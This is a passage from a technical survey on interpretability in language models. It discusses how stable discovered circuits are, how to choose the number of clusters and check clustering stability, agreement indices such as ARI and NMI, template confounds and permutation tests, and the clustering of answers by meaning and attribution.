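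Averaging over prompts should reduce the noise. With a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5%. But a circuit depends on the ranking of edges, and many edges near the cut-off have almost the same mean. If the true means of two edges differ by 2% and their errors are independent, a sample of 100 prompts will put them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. Near the cut-off, such a reversal can change which edge is included in the circuit.

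### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the combined effect by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG discovery from scratch on each. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

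| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |

They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight cases reaches it. However, several of the Llama circuits were poor. Those for IOI and subject-verb agreement disagreed with the model on at least two thirds of the prompts. They were probably also tiny, since the seven settings compared for the Instruct model gave IOI circuits of only 3 to 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have a similarity of only 5/9, or 0.56.

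When Méloux and colleagues drew entirely new prompts from the same generator instead of bootstrapping old ones, average overlap rose from 0.56 to 0.79. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.39 to 0.86, while the circuit error fell from 0.66 to 0.15. This is hard to explain, because new prompts should vary at least as much as resampled ones if the datasets are of the same size and kind. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, and the low bootstrap figures may overstate how unstable a well-run discovery is.

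Méloux and colleagues also found a stable core of edges when they varied the resampling, the attribution method and the pruning together in GPT-2 small. This produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

Some of the instability comes from the attribution method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and compared the circuits from every pair of subsamples, using four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from CEAP, their conductance-based method, overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the improvement didn't come from picking the same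 irrelevant edges every time.

Wu and colleagues ran each template separately, so differences between templates couldn't add to the variation. A better estimator can reduce only the error in the scores. If the model processes two prompts differently, their scores will differ even when computed exactly, and a circuit averaged over both will still change with the proportion of each in the sample.

### How much overlap to expect within one variant

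To interpret an overlap of 0.5 between the circuits of two clusters, a researcher needs to know how much two circuits for the same kind of prompt would overlap. Rai and colleagues measured this by splitting the prompts of a single variant into two halves and finding a circuit on each. The average Jaccard similarity between the two circuits was 0.58. Two random sets, each with 5% of the edges, have a similarity of 0.026.

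Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges. The circuits for the two halves therefore share about 73% of their edges, far above the 5% expected by chance. But about a quarter of each circuit differs even though the kind of prompt is the same.

Many of the differences between variants are no larger than this. Among the variant pairs in the transfer test, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Only the pairs that failed both ways were clearly lower, at 0.45. The variants' circuits came from full discovery sets but the benchmark came from halves, so two full-sized samples of one variant would probably overlap by somewhat more than 0.58.

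The benchmark also has to match the circuits in size, since large circuits overlap more by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares discovered circuits with random ones of the same size, using an instability score based on Jaccard similarity. The discovered circuits scored 0.27 and the random ones 0.42, a much smaller difference from chance than 0.58 versus 0.026.

Unequal sizes can make circuits look less alike than they are. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), IOI circuits from different random seeds had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.53, yet 93% of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one. A circuit's edges can also change without much effect on the steering vectors built from it, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built such vectors from circuits in Gemma 2 2B. With new examples, the circuits' edges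 overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

One pair of circuits is seldom enough to show a difference between groups. In the word-frequency experiments by Makou and colleagues, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands in only 65% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the model. They calculate that two to five extractions per band would detect the difference with 80% probability. They used three per band, which was too few for one of the five models. The software library by Seth and colleagues includes a similar check, repeating circuit discovery on three resamples by default.

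Clustering makes the problem worse because each cluster holds only part of the data. In Rai and colleagues' mixture for Llama, the algorithm sorted about 600 discovery prompts into 11 clusters, an average of about 55 each. Circuits from so few prompts are likely to be noisier than the benchmark's. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that the overlap between repeated circuits rose steadily with the number of examples. A useful test would bootstrap the circuits of each cluster and of random groups of the same size. If clustering has separated different computations, the cluster circuits should be more stable than the random groups' circuits, because the prompts behind each one are more alike.

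### The gap statistic

More clusters always allow a tighter fit, so a researcher can't choose the number of clusters, $k$, by minimizing distances within clusters. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed in 2001, compares the fit with the fit the same algorithm gets on data without any clusters.

Let $W_k$ be the total squared distance from the prompts to their cluster centres. The researcher generates $B$ featureless datasets, clusters each into $k$ groups, and computes

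$$
\text{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_k^{(b)} - \log W_k ,
$$

where $W_k^{(b)}$ is the same total for featureless dataset $b$. A large gap means that the real data divide into $k$ groups much better than featureless data do. The rule is to take the smallest $k$ for which

$$
\text{Gap}(k) \geq \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}, \qquad s_k = \sigma_k\sqrt{1 + 1/B},
$$

with $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of $\log W_k^{(b)}$ over the featureless datasets. For example, suppose the gaps for two, three and four clusters are 0.40, 0.62 and 0.63, and $s$ is always 0.02. Two clusters fail the test, because 0.40 is less than 0.60. Three pass it, because 0.62 is more than 0.61.

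Rai and colleagues used 20 featureless datasets, each spread evenly over the smallest box containing the compressed profiles. They tried every $k$ from 2 to 20, so their procedure could not return a single cluster containing all the prompts.

They applied the rule to three kinds of mixture. The first combines several tasks, and the second combines many variants of one task. The table shows how many clusters four versions of their pipeline chose for these mixtures. The versions differ in clustering algorithm or compression method.

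| Mixture | Model | Variants in it | Clusters chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks | GPT-2 | 6 | 6, 7, 7, 12 |
| Several tasks | Qwen | 8 | 7, 8, 12, 13 |
| Several tasks | Llama | 13 | 9, 11, 11, 11 |
| IOI | GPT-2 | 6 | 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| IOI | Qwen | 6 | 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| IOI | Llama | 6 | 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Entity binding | Qwen | 10 | 5, 6, 6, 7 |
| Entity binding | Llama | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

On GPT-2's mixture of two tasks, hierarchical clustering gave 6 groups, both versions of k-means gave 7, and a method that repeatedly splits the most spread-out group gave 12. The published clusters are based on the count of 7. All the methods clustered the same profiles, so a claim that GPT-2 has seven mechanisms for these prompts would depend largely on the choice of algorithm.

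The third kind of mixture contains variants that differ in only one respect, such as IOI with two people, three people or filler. The rule produced a median of 10 clusters for these mixtures, far too many for two or three variants. Prompts of one variant were scattered over several clusters, so Rai and colleagues set $k$ by hand. They regard choosing it automatically as an open problem.

The same rule finds two groups among ten variants of entity binding but about ten groups among two or three variants, which is odd. One explanation is that the profiles have structure at several scales, with the largest differences between tasks, smaller ones between variants, and perhaps still smaller ones between individual names and objects. The rule may stop at the largest differences present and pick up smaller ones only when the researcher removes the larger ones. If so, no single number of clusters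 is correct, and a dendrogram showing all the levels would be more informative than a single count.

### Whether the groups are discrete

All these methods assume that there are groups to count. Results on entity binding give some reason to doubt this. For lists of eight items in Qwen, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each position that the prompt could ask about. Circuits for neighbouring positions had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, at least as high as the split-half benchmark. Similarity fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions, with no obvious place to divide the list.

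The circuits' behaviour looks less gradual. Rai and colleagues tested the circuit found for the first position on all eight positions. Its faithfulness was 0.80 on the first, fell from 0.89 on the second to 0.68 on the seventh, and then dropped to 0.27 on the eighth. The first circuit therefore seems to lack something needed for the last position, which fits the finding that prompts about that position formed their own cluster. The model's circuits may change gradually across the earlier positions and abruptly at the last, but the edge overlaps alone would have shown only the gradual change.

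Clustering algorithms handle continuous variation badly. For example, profiles might be spread evenly along a line if the model's reliance on one mechanism rose smoothly with position. K-means with $k = 2$ would then cut the line in the middle and return two groups, even though the prompts just either side of the cut are nearly identical.

The gap statistic doesn't reliably guard against this, because the line may curve. Cutting a curve into $k$ equal pieces makes each piece $1/k$ as long, so $\log W_k$ falls by about $2\log k$. Cutting a 20-dimensional box with equal sides into $k$ pieces makes each piece only slightly narrower, so $\log W_k$ falls by about $\frac{2}{20}\log k$. If the curve winds through all 20 dimensions, the gap therefore grows by roughly $1.9\log k$, and the rule keeps adding clusters. This could be one reason the rule produced ten groups for two or three variants, though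 nobody has tested that.

A better way to test whether the suspected groups are discrete is to add prompts that fall between them. If two clusters correspond to short and long lists, the researcher can add prompts with lists of every length in between and plot each prompt's position on the line between the two cluster centres. The middle of the line should stay sparse if the groups are real and fill in if they are two ends of a gradient.

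### Prompts that combine mechanisms

Clusters can also mislead when one prompt uses several distinct mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this for lists, where position, the name in the question and a direct pointer to the answer all contribute. Rai and colleagues cite two similar cases. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall facts by adding the contributions of several independent mechanisms.

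When a prompt can use several mechanisms at once, the number of clusters does not measure the number of mechanisms. Three mechanisms can combine in seven ways, counting each one alone, and ten can combine in 1,023. A clustering algorithm might return the common combinations, or group prompts by whichever mechanism has the highest scores. This is why Michaud and colleagues were troubled by the assumption that each prompt relies on a single skill.

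Soft membership replaces the single label with a set of weights. In one version, each prompt's profile is a blend of a few typical profiles:

$$
s_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\, m_j, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij} = 1,
$$

where $m_j$ is the typical profile of mechanism $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is its share in prompt $i$. A prompt about the first item in a list might have a weight of 0.9 on position, while a prompt about the fifth has 0.3 on position and the rest on the other two mechanisms. Rosser's gradient atoms are a relative of this approach, without the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

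Some soft clustering methods, such as Gaussian mixture models, assume that every prompt belongs to exactly one group and compute the probability of each group. Weights of 0.5 on two groups then mean that it is uncertain which mechanism the prompt uses, whereas in the blend they mean that the prompt uses both equally.

With the blend, the researcher still has to choose $k$, and several sets of typical profiles may fit equally well. For example, if every prompt uses two mechanisms in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, the researcher can't tell from the data what either would look like alone. A few prompts that rely almost entirely on one mechanism help to identify its profile.

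Adding profiles also assumes that mechanisms don't interact. The backup heads in GPT-2 small violate this, because they matter only when the name movers fail. The weights therefore need a causal test. In the list task, a higher weight on position should predict that the answer follows the position more often when an experimenter swaps internal states between prompts.

### A bootstrap check for clusters

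Whatever the number of clusters, the researcher should find out whether they reappear in new samples. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, reviews ways to do this. For attribution profiles, a bootstrap version could go as follows:

1. Compute each prompt's profile once. A profile doesn't depend on the other prompts, so this expensive step needs no repetition.
2. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. It will contain about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once.
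3. Repeat every step that uses the whole sample, including the compression, and cluster the result into $k$ groups.
4. Assign all the original prompts to the nearest of the new cluster centres. Every resample then yields a partition of the same prompts.
5. Do this 100 times and measure how much the partitions differ.
6. Run the same procedure on scrambled data, made by shuffling the scores of each edge among the prompts. This keeps the range of every edge's scores but destroys the patterns across edges.
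7. Repeat for each plausible $k$.

For step 5, a simple measure is the share of prompts that change groups, after matching the groups of one partition to those of the other as well as possible. If $d(C_b, C_{b'})$ is this share for resamples $b$ and $b'$, the instability is the average

$$
\text{Instab}(k) = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} d(C_b, C_{b'}).
$$

The scrambled data in step 6 are necessary because instability tends to rise with $k$ even when there are no clusters. Without a correction, the most stable number of clusters would often be 2. Von Luxburg describes dividing the instability of the real data by that of the scrambled data, but reports that this often made no difference in practice.

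Average instability can hide an unstable small cluster. If a cluster of 20 prompts among 1,000 dissolves in every other resample, the average barely changes, since at most 2% of the prompts move. It therefore helps to record how often a similar cluster reappears for each one.

When prompts come from templates, resampling them also reveals little about how the clusters would change with new wordings. Franco and colleagues' 3,000 IOI prompts used only 15 wordings in two name orders, so practically every resample contains all 30 combinations. Their clusters could be stable across these resamples and still change if a sixteenth wording were added. Testing for this requires resampling whole wordings, leaving some out each time.

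### Why a stable number can still be wrong

Stability seems a natural way to choose $k$. Suppose the data have four equal groups at the corners of a square. With $k = 2$, the algorithm sometimes separates left from right and sometimes top from bottom. With $k = 5$, it has to split one of the four groups, and which one depends on the sample. Only $k = 4$ gives the same clusters every time.

The example depends on the symmetry of the square. Suppose instead that three groups of $n$ prompts each lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10. With $k = 2$, merging the groups at 0 and 1 adds $0.5n$ to the total squared distance, while merging those at 1 and 10 adds $40.5n$. K-means will therefore merge the groups at 0 and 1 in practically every sample, so the two-cluster solution is stable even though there are three groups.

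In a mixture of additions, ABBA prompts and BABA prompts, the additions would probably lie far from the rest. A split into two clusters would then be very stable and would suggest that IOI has one mechanism, whether or not the model handles the two name orders differently.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that, with enough data, an algorithm that minimises an objective, such as the total squared distance, is stable if there is a single best solution and unstable if several tie for best. Whether there is a tie depends on the symmetries of the data, which may be unrelated to the number of groups. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is not well suited to choosing that number.

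The best division of the evenly filled line into two is always at the middle, so a large sample will give a stable boundary between groups that don't exist. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that clusters are stable if few data points lie near the boundaries, but that stable clusters can still have many points there. They also found that stability in a finite sample guarantees nothing about the true stability without strong assumptions about the data.

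The check is more useful for rejecting clusters. If a division changes with every resample, nobody should interpret its groups as mechanisms. In practice, the k-means algorithm can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Running it from many starting points on the same data shows how much of the instability comes from the algorithm rather than the sample.

### How many prompts a rare mechanism needs

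A mechanism that the model uses on few prompts may be missing from the sample altogether. If it serves a share $p$ of prompts and the researcher draws $n$ independently, the number $X$ that use it follows a binomial distribution:

$$
P(X < 5) = \sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.
$$

For a mechanism used on 2% of prompts, the results are:

| Prompts in the sample | Expected number that use it | Probability of fewer than five |
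|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 600 | 12 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.000015 |

If a mechanism is used on 2% of prompts, a sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of containing no examples of it. A 95% chance of at least five examples takes about 460 prompts, and at least twenty takes about 1,400. These figures assume independent draws. If the mechanism depends on the wording and the researcher used only 15 wordings, a thousand prompts may still contain no example.

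Five examples don't guarantee a cluster either. k-means looks for the division that most reduces the total squared distance, and splitting a large group can achieve more than isolating a small one. Suppose most prompts form one bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ along its widest direction, and the rare prompts lie at a distance $D$ in another direction. Isolating the rare prompts reduces the total by $np(1-p)D^2$. Cutting the cloud in half reduces it by about $n(1-p)\frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2$. With $k = 2$, the algorithm therefore isolates the rare prompts only if

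$$
D > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi p}}.
$$

A group that makes up 2% of the prompts ($p = 0.02$) has to lie about 5.6 standard deviations from the main cloud to get its own cluster. The number of prompts cancels out, so a larger sample doesn't help. Increasing the number of clusters, $k$, does help, but it also splits the main cloud into meaningless pieces.

A more effective remedy is to raise $p$ by collecting more prompts of the rare kind. If they make up 20% of the sample, the required distance drops to about 1.8 standard deviations. But the researcher has to know what kind of prompt to look for, which brings back some of the human judgement that clustering was supposed to replace. One compromise is to cluster an ordinary sample first, find the prompts on which their cluster's circuit works badly, and write more prompts like those.

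Some methods for making circuits more stable could remove components that matter for only a small share of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which deals with image models, repeats discovery with random parts of the dataset deleted and keeps only the components that appear consistently. The resulting circuits are highly repeatable, but a component that matters for only 2% of the examples may appear in some runs and not others, depending on whether a handful of those examples were deleted. The procedure would probably leave it out.

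Finding a circuit for the rare mechanism takes far more data than detecting it. Rai and colleagues used 600 discovery prompts per variant, so the halves that gave an overlap of 0.58 presumably had 300 each. If a mechanism is used on 2% of prompts, collecting 300 examples of it from an ordinary sample would take about 15,000 prompts. A researcher can reduce that number by sampling broadly only until the small cluster appears, then writing the remaining examples and checking that their profiles fall into the same cluster.

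## What agreement between clusters and task labels shows

Once the clusters reappear in new samples, the researcher can compare them with the task labels. The researcher makes a table with one row per label and one column per cluster, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of prompts with label $i$ in cluster $j$. An index of agreement summarizes the table as one number. A high number can result from how the model works or from how the researcher chose the prompts, and the researcher can't tell which from the index alone.

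### Purity, the adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information

Purity is the simplest index. Give every cluster the label that most of its members have, and count the share of the $N$ prompts for which that label is right:

$$
\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i n_{ij}
$$

If every prompt is its own cluster, each cluster trivially gets the right label. The sum is then $N$ and purity is 1, although the clustering has grouped nothing. More generally, splitting a cluster never lowers purity, so researchers can't use purity to compare clusterings with different numbers of clusters.

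The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this by counting pairs of prompts that share both a label and a cluster, and subtracting the number expected by chance:

$$
\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{N}{2}}
$$

Here $A$ is the number of pairs that share a label, $B$ is the number that share a cluster, and $E$ is the expected number that share both if the researcher assigns the prompts at random to clusters of the same sizes. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

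Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a prompt's cluster $K$ reduces uncertainty about its label $L$:

$$
\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(L;K)}{H(L)+H(K)}, \qquad I(L;K) = \sum_{ij}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i\,b_j}
$$

The entropies $H(L)$ and $H(K)$ measure how uncertain a prompt's label and cluster are before either is known, $a_i$ is the number of prompts with label $i$, and $b_j$ is the number in cluster $j$. NMI ranges from 0 to 1 but is not corrected for chance.

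For 100 prompts, 50 from each of two tasks, the indices come out as follows.

| Clusters | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equal ones for each task | 1 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Every prompt alone | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| All prompts together | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In Rai and colleagues' mixed datasets, GPT-2's prompts from two tasks formed seven clusters, and no cluster contained prompts from both tasks. Purity is therefore 1, but the ARI must be lower because many pairs of prompts from the same task are in different clusters.

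ARI and NMI don't change if labels and clusters swap places. If two equal tasks each split evenly into two separate clusters, the ARI is 0.49, and it is the same if four equal tasks merge in pairs into two clusters. These results would mean opposite things for the labels, so the researcher has to read the table of counts as well as the index.

### Four outcomes and their rival explanations

| Outcome | If the clusters reflect mechanisms | Other explanations |
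|---|---|---|
| Each label has its own cluster | The model handles the tasks differently | The tasks differ in wording, answers or the rule for corrupting prompts |
| One label splits into several clusters | The task covers several mechanisms | The clusters follow wording, or the researcher asked for too many |
| Several labels share a cluster | The tasks share a mechanism | The unit is too coarse, or the researcher asked for too few clusters |
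| Clusters cut across the labels | The model divides the prompts along other lines | The clusters follow length, template or the model's confidence |

A match between clusters and task labels is the result people are least likely to question and the easiest to get by accident. Any visible difference between two tasks can produce it. In Rai and colleagues' mixed datasets, no two tasks shared a template, so differences between templates alone could have produced a match.

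When prompts with the same task label fall into different clusters, the prompts may differ only in wording, or their circuits may differ in structure but not in function, as in phantom specialization. The split is more informative if each cluster's circuit also fails on the other clusters' prompts.

A merge is weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism unless the same pipeline can separate prompts known to use different mechanisms. The researcher should therefore include a pair of tasks that ought to separate before interpreting a pair that merged.

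Clusters that cut across the labels don't prove that the labels are wrong, because k-means with two clusters finds only the largest division in the data. Suppose the profiles differ strongly by template and somewhat less by task. Two clusters would follow the template and have an ARI of about zero against the task, even though the model distinguishes the tasks. Four clusters might separate every combination of task and template, which would raise the ARI against the task to 0.49.

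### When the clusters follow the template

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts, 50 additions and 50 subtractions, each written in one of two templates. One template uses symbols ("7 + 2 =") and the other uses words ("Seven plus two is"). If the profiles depend only on the template, the algorithm puts all the symbol prompts in one cluster and all the word prompts in the other. The agreement between clusters and task labels then depends on how the researcher distributed the templates across the two tasks.

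| Additions (symbols, words) | Subtractions (symbols, words) | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 40, 10 | 10, 40 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 50, 0 | 0, 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 25 prompts in each combination, every cell of the table has $\binom{25}{2} = 300$ pairs, for a total of 1,200. Both $A$ and $B$ are 2,450, and there are 4,950 pairs overall, so

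$$
E = \frac{2450^2}{4950} \approx 1212.6, \qquad \text{ARI} = \frac{1200-1212.6}{2450-1212.6} \approx -0.01.
$$

The index is slightly negative because a perfectly even table has a little less agreement than random clusters usually produce.

If all the additions use symbols and all the subtractions use words, the ARI against the task is 1. The model has treated the prompts the same way as before, and only the researcher's choice of prompts has changed. The clusters can't show whether the difference in operation or the difference in notation produced them. An uneven mixture may be more misleading in practice, because an ARI of 0.35 looks like a real but imperfect match with the task.

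### Why the labels have to be crossed with everything else

The remedy is to use every template with every task. To see why this works, let $T$ be the template. For any table of prompts,

$$
I(L;K) \;\leq\; I(L;T) + I(L;K \mid T).
$$

The first term on the right measures how well the template predicts the task, which depends on the dataset and not on the model. The second measures how well the clusters predict the task among prompts that share a template. When clusters follow the template exactly, the second term is zero, so all the agreement comes from the first. In the uneven example above, both sides equal 0.19 nats.

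If each task appears equally often with each template, the first term is zero. Any remaining agreement must come from prompts that share a template, so the template alone can't explain it.

The same argument applies if $T$ stands for any combination of properties. Four of them need particular attention.

- **Wording.** Each template should serve every task, with only the words that define the task changing.
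- **Length.** Token counts should match, because some attribution methods have thresholds that depend on length.
- **Answer token.** "5 + 2" and "9 − 2" have the same answer, so additions and subtractions can share a set of answers.
- **Difficulty.** The model should be about equally confident on each task, as measured by its logit difference.

The rule for making corrupted prompts should also be the same for every task.

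Balancing each property separately isn't enough. Suppose each task has equal numbers of short and long prompts, and equal numbers in symbols and words, but the additions are short when written in symbols and long when written in words, while the subtractions are the reverse. Length and wording together then identify the task, so clusters based on the combination would have an ARI of 1.

A full crossing quickly becomes large. Two tasks, five wordings, three lengths, four answers and two levels of difficulty give 240 combinations, or 2,400 prompts at ten each. Some crossings are also impossible. An ordinary IOI prompt and an addition prompt can't have the same answer, because one needs a name and the other a number. Kisako and colleagues came closer with one task that asks for the value of an expression and another that asks for the expression in words, but the answers still differ. Matching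 prompts on confidence to control for difficulty can also cause problems. If two tasks use different mechanisms, one may be more reliable than the other, and matching would then discard typical prompts from both.

Franco and colleagues' IOI dataset satisfies the rule for wording because every wording appears equally often in both name orders. Wording therefore can't explain the split by name order in GPT-2 small. But name order only distinguishes variants within a task, and there is almost no comparable evidence for the labels of whole tasks.

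### Shuffling labels within each template

A permutation test checks whether agreement exceeds chance. The ordinary version shuffles the labels among all the prompts and can't detect a confound. In the uneven example, it would give a p-value below one in ten million even though the model ignored the task.

The test needs to shuffle labels only among prompts that match on everything else:

1. Cluster the prompts without using the labels, and compute the ARI against the labels.
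2. Divide the prompts into strata, so that those in one stratum have the same wording, length, answer and level of difficulty.
3. Shuffle the labels within each stratum and compute the ARI again. The clusters stay fixed, so this takes very little computation.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of all the ARIs, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

With templates as strata, every shuffle in the uneven example gives the same table as before, because all the prompts in a stratum are in the same cluster. The p-value is therefore 1, which is correct. It is also 1 when each task has its own template, but then it is because each stratum has only one label, so shuffling changes nothing and the question can't be answered from the data.

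If tasks can't share templates, an alternative is to write several templates for each task and shuffle whole templates between tasks. The number of templates then limits how small the p-value can be, however many prompts each template generates. There are 252 ways to assign ten templates to two tasks with five each. Swapping the names of the two tasks leaves the ARI unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three templates per task, it is 0.1. This method protects against the quirks of a single template but not against a difference shared by all of a task's templates, such as digits in every arithmetic prompt.

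A small p-value also doesn't measure how strongly the clusters and task labels agree. Suppose one cluster of 500 prompts is 55% task A and 45% task B, and a second cluster of 500 has the reverse proportions. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.002, but the ARI is only 0.009. One would conclude that the profiles contain some information about the task, but that the clusters are nearly useless for recovering it.

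### Nine categories of attribution graph

People sort prompts by narrow task labels such as "addition", but also into much broader categories. Michael J. Kenney compared nine of these broader categories using a tool called circuit-motifs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists the tool among community projects for Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs.

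Kenney took 99 graphs from the site. Their prompts covered arithmetic, code, creative writing, factual recall, multi-hop reasoning, multilingual prompts, logical reasoning, and safety, and some were uncategorized. For each graph, the tool counts how often each of the 16 possible patterns of connection among three nodes, called motifs, occurs. One motif is the feedforward loop, in which one node influences another both directly and through a third. The tool then compares the counts with those in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the graph. This gives each graph 16 scores, which Kenney scaled to the same overall magnitude for every graph.

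The categories looked much alike. Their average profiles had cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998, and feedforward loops were unusually common in all 99 graphs. Kenney shuffled the category labels 10,000 times and found no pair of categories significantly more similar than expected by chance. Scores for 11 of the 16 individual motifs differed significantly between categories.

The shuffling test looked for categories that resemble each other unusually closely. A test of the labels would instead compare whether graphs in the same category are more alike than graphs in different ones. Kenney also found that random groups had average profiles closer to the overall mean than the real categories did. That hints at some real difference between categories, though differences in graph size or prompt length could also produce it. Unscaled motif scores rise steeply with the number of edges (rank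 correlation 0.86).

Part of the similarity probably comes from the comparison with rewired graphs. Patterns in which two nodes influence each other were far rarer in the real graphs than in the rewired ones. Such patterns are practically impossible in an attribution graph because its edges run from earlier layers to later ones. The rewiring apparently didn't fully preserve this direction, or the patterns would be impossible in the rewired graphs too. If it didn't, the shared profile partly reflects that transformers have no loops.

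The sample is also small for nine categories, with an average of 11 graphs each. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, two groups of 11 would have to differ by about two standard deviations on a given score to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. A sample this small can show that nearly all the graphs share a property, but it can't show that safety prompts, or any other category, lack a distinctive structure. Motifs also record how features connect but not which features they are, so two prompts could have identical motif profiles without sharing any features.

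### Grouping answers by meaning and by attribution

Labels can also apply to what the model writes. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) asked whether answers to the same question have similar attributions when their meanings are similar. They used 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 distinct answers to each from Qwen3-8B, an open model.

They described each answer in two ways. A separate model turned its meaning into a vector. A second vector recorded how much each feature active in the question contributed to the logits of the answer's tokens, averaged over those tokens. The clustering then minimises

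$$
H(C) + \beta\left[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\text{attribution}}\right]
$$

where $H(C)$ is an entropy that rises with the number of clusters, and each $D$ is the average distance from an answer to the centre of its cluster. A higher $\beta$ gives more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on meaning. The number of clusters comes out of the calculation, although the researcher influences it through $\beta$.

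To see how much the two groupings differ, Cho and colleagues also ran k-means on meaning alone and on attribution alone. In one typical setting with equally fine clusters, grouping by meaning gave average distances of 0.13 in meaning and 42.1 in attribution, while grouping by attribution gave 0.18 and 29.5. Each grouping gave the smaller distance on its own measure, but the two are related. When nearly all the answers are in one cluster, the distance in meaning is 0.26, so grouping by attribution achieves roughly 60% of the reduction that grouping by meaning does.

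The joint method had the lowest combined distance in 94% of settings, but the distances don't seem comparable. The joint method's average attribution distance is 18.9 with nearly everything in one cluster, while that of k-means on attribution is 45.1 with more clusters. Splitting the same data into more clusters can't increase the distance to the best centres, so the two distances must have been calculated differently.

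One question was who sang "If god was one of us?". At the coarsest level, the joint clusters separated answers about a solo artist, answers that described a band's members, and answers with plainer formatting. The artists named varied widely within each cluster, so the clusters would not have matched labels based on the artist.

Clusters like these are to be expected, because the attributions can differ only through the answer's words and the way later positions use the question. The features in the question are identical for all 500 answers, since later tokens can't change a transformer's activity at earlier ones. The clusters are therefore useful for finding which parts of a question support which kind of answer, but they are poor evidence of different ways to compute the same answer.

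Cho and colleagues used steering to test whether the attributions have a causal effect. For each cluster, they took the most central answer and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They strengthened or weakened these features and measured how the logits of answers in the cluster changed. The table gives the range of rank correlations between steering strength and the change in logits.

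| Model and questions | Central answer, joint cluster | Random answer, joint cluster | Central answer, meaning cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ambiguous questions | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

On ambiguous questions, features from joint clusters had a modest effect in the expected direction, and features from meaning clusters had none. Results on exam questions were much less consistent. In the smaller model, a random member of the cluster worked as well as the central one. In the larger model, steering hardly worked, and the strongest change meant to lower the logits raised them by 4.0 to 5.1 on average. The tests omitted clusters based on attribution alone, so they can't show whether adding meaning helped.

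### Refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy

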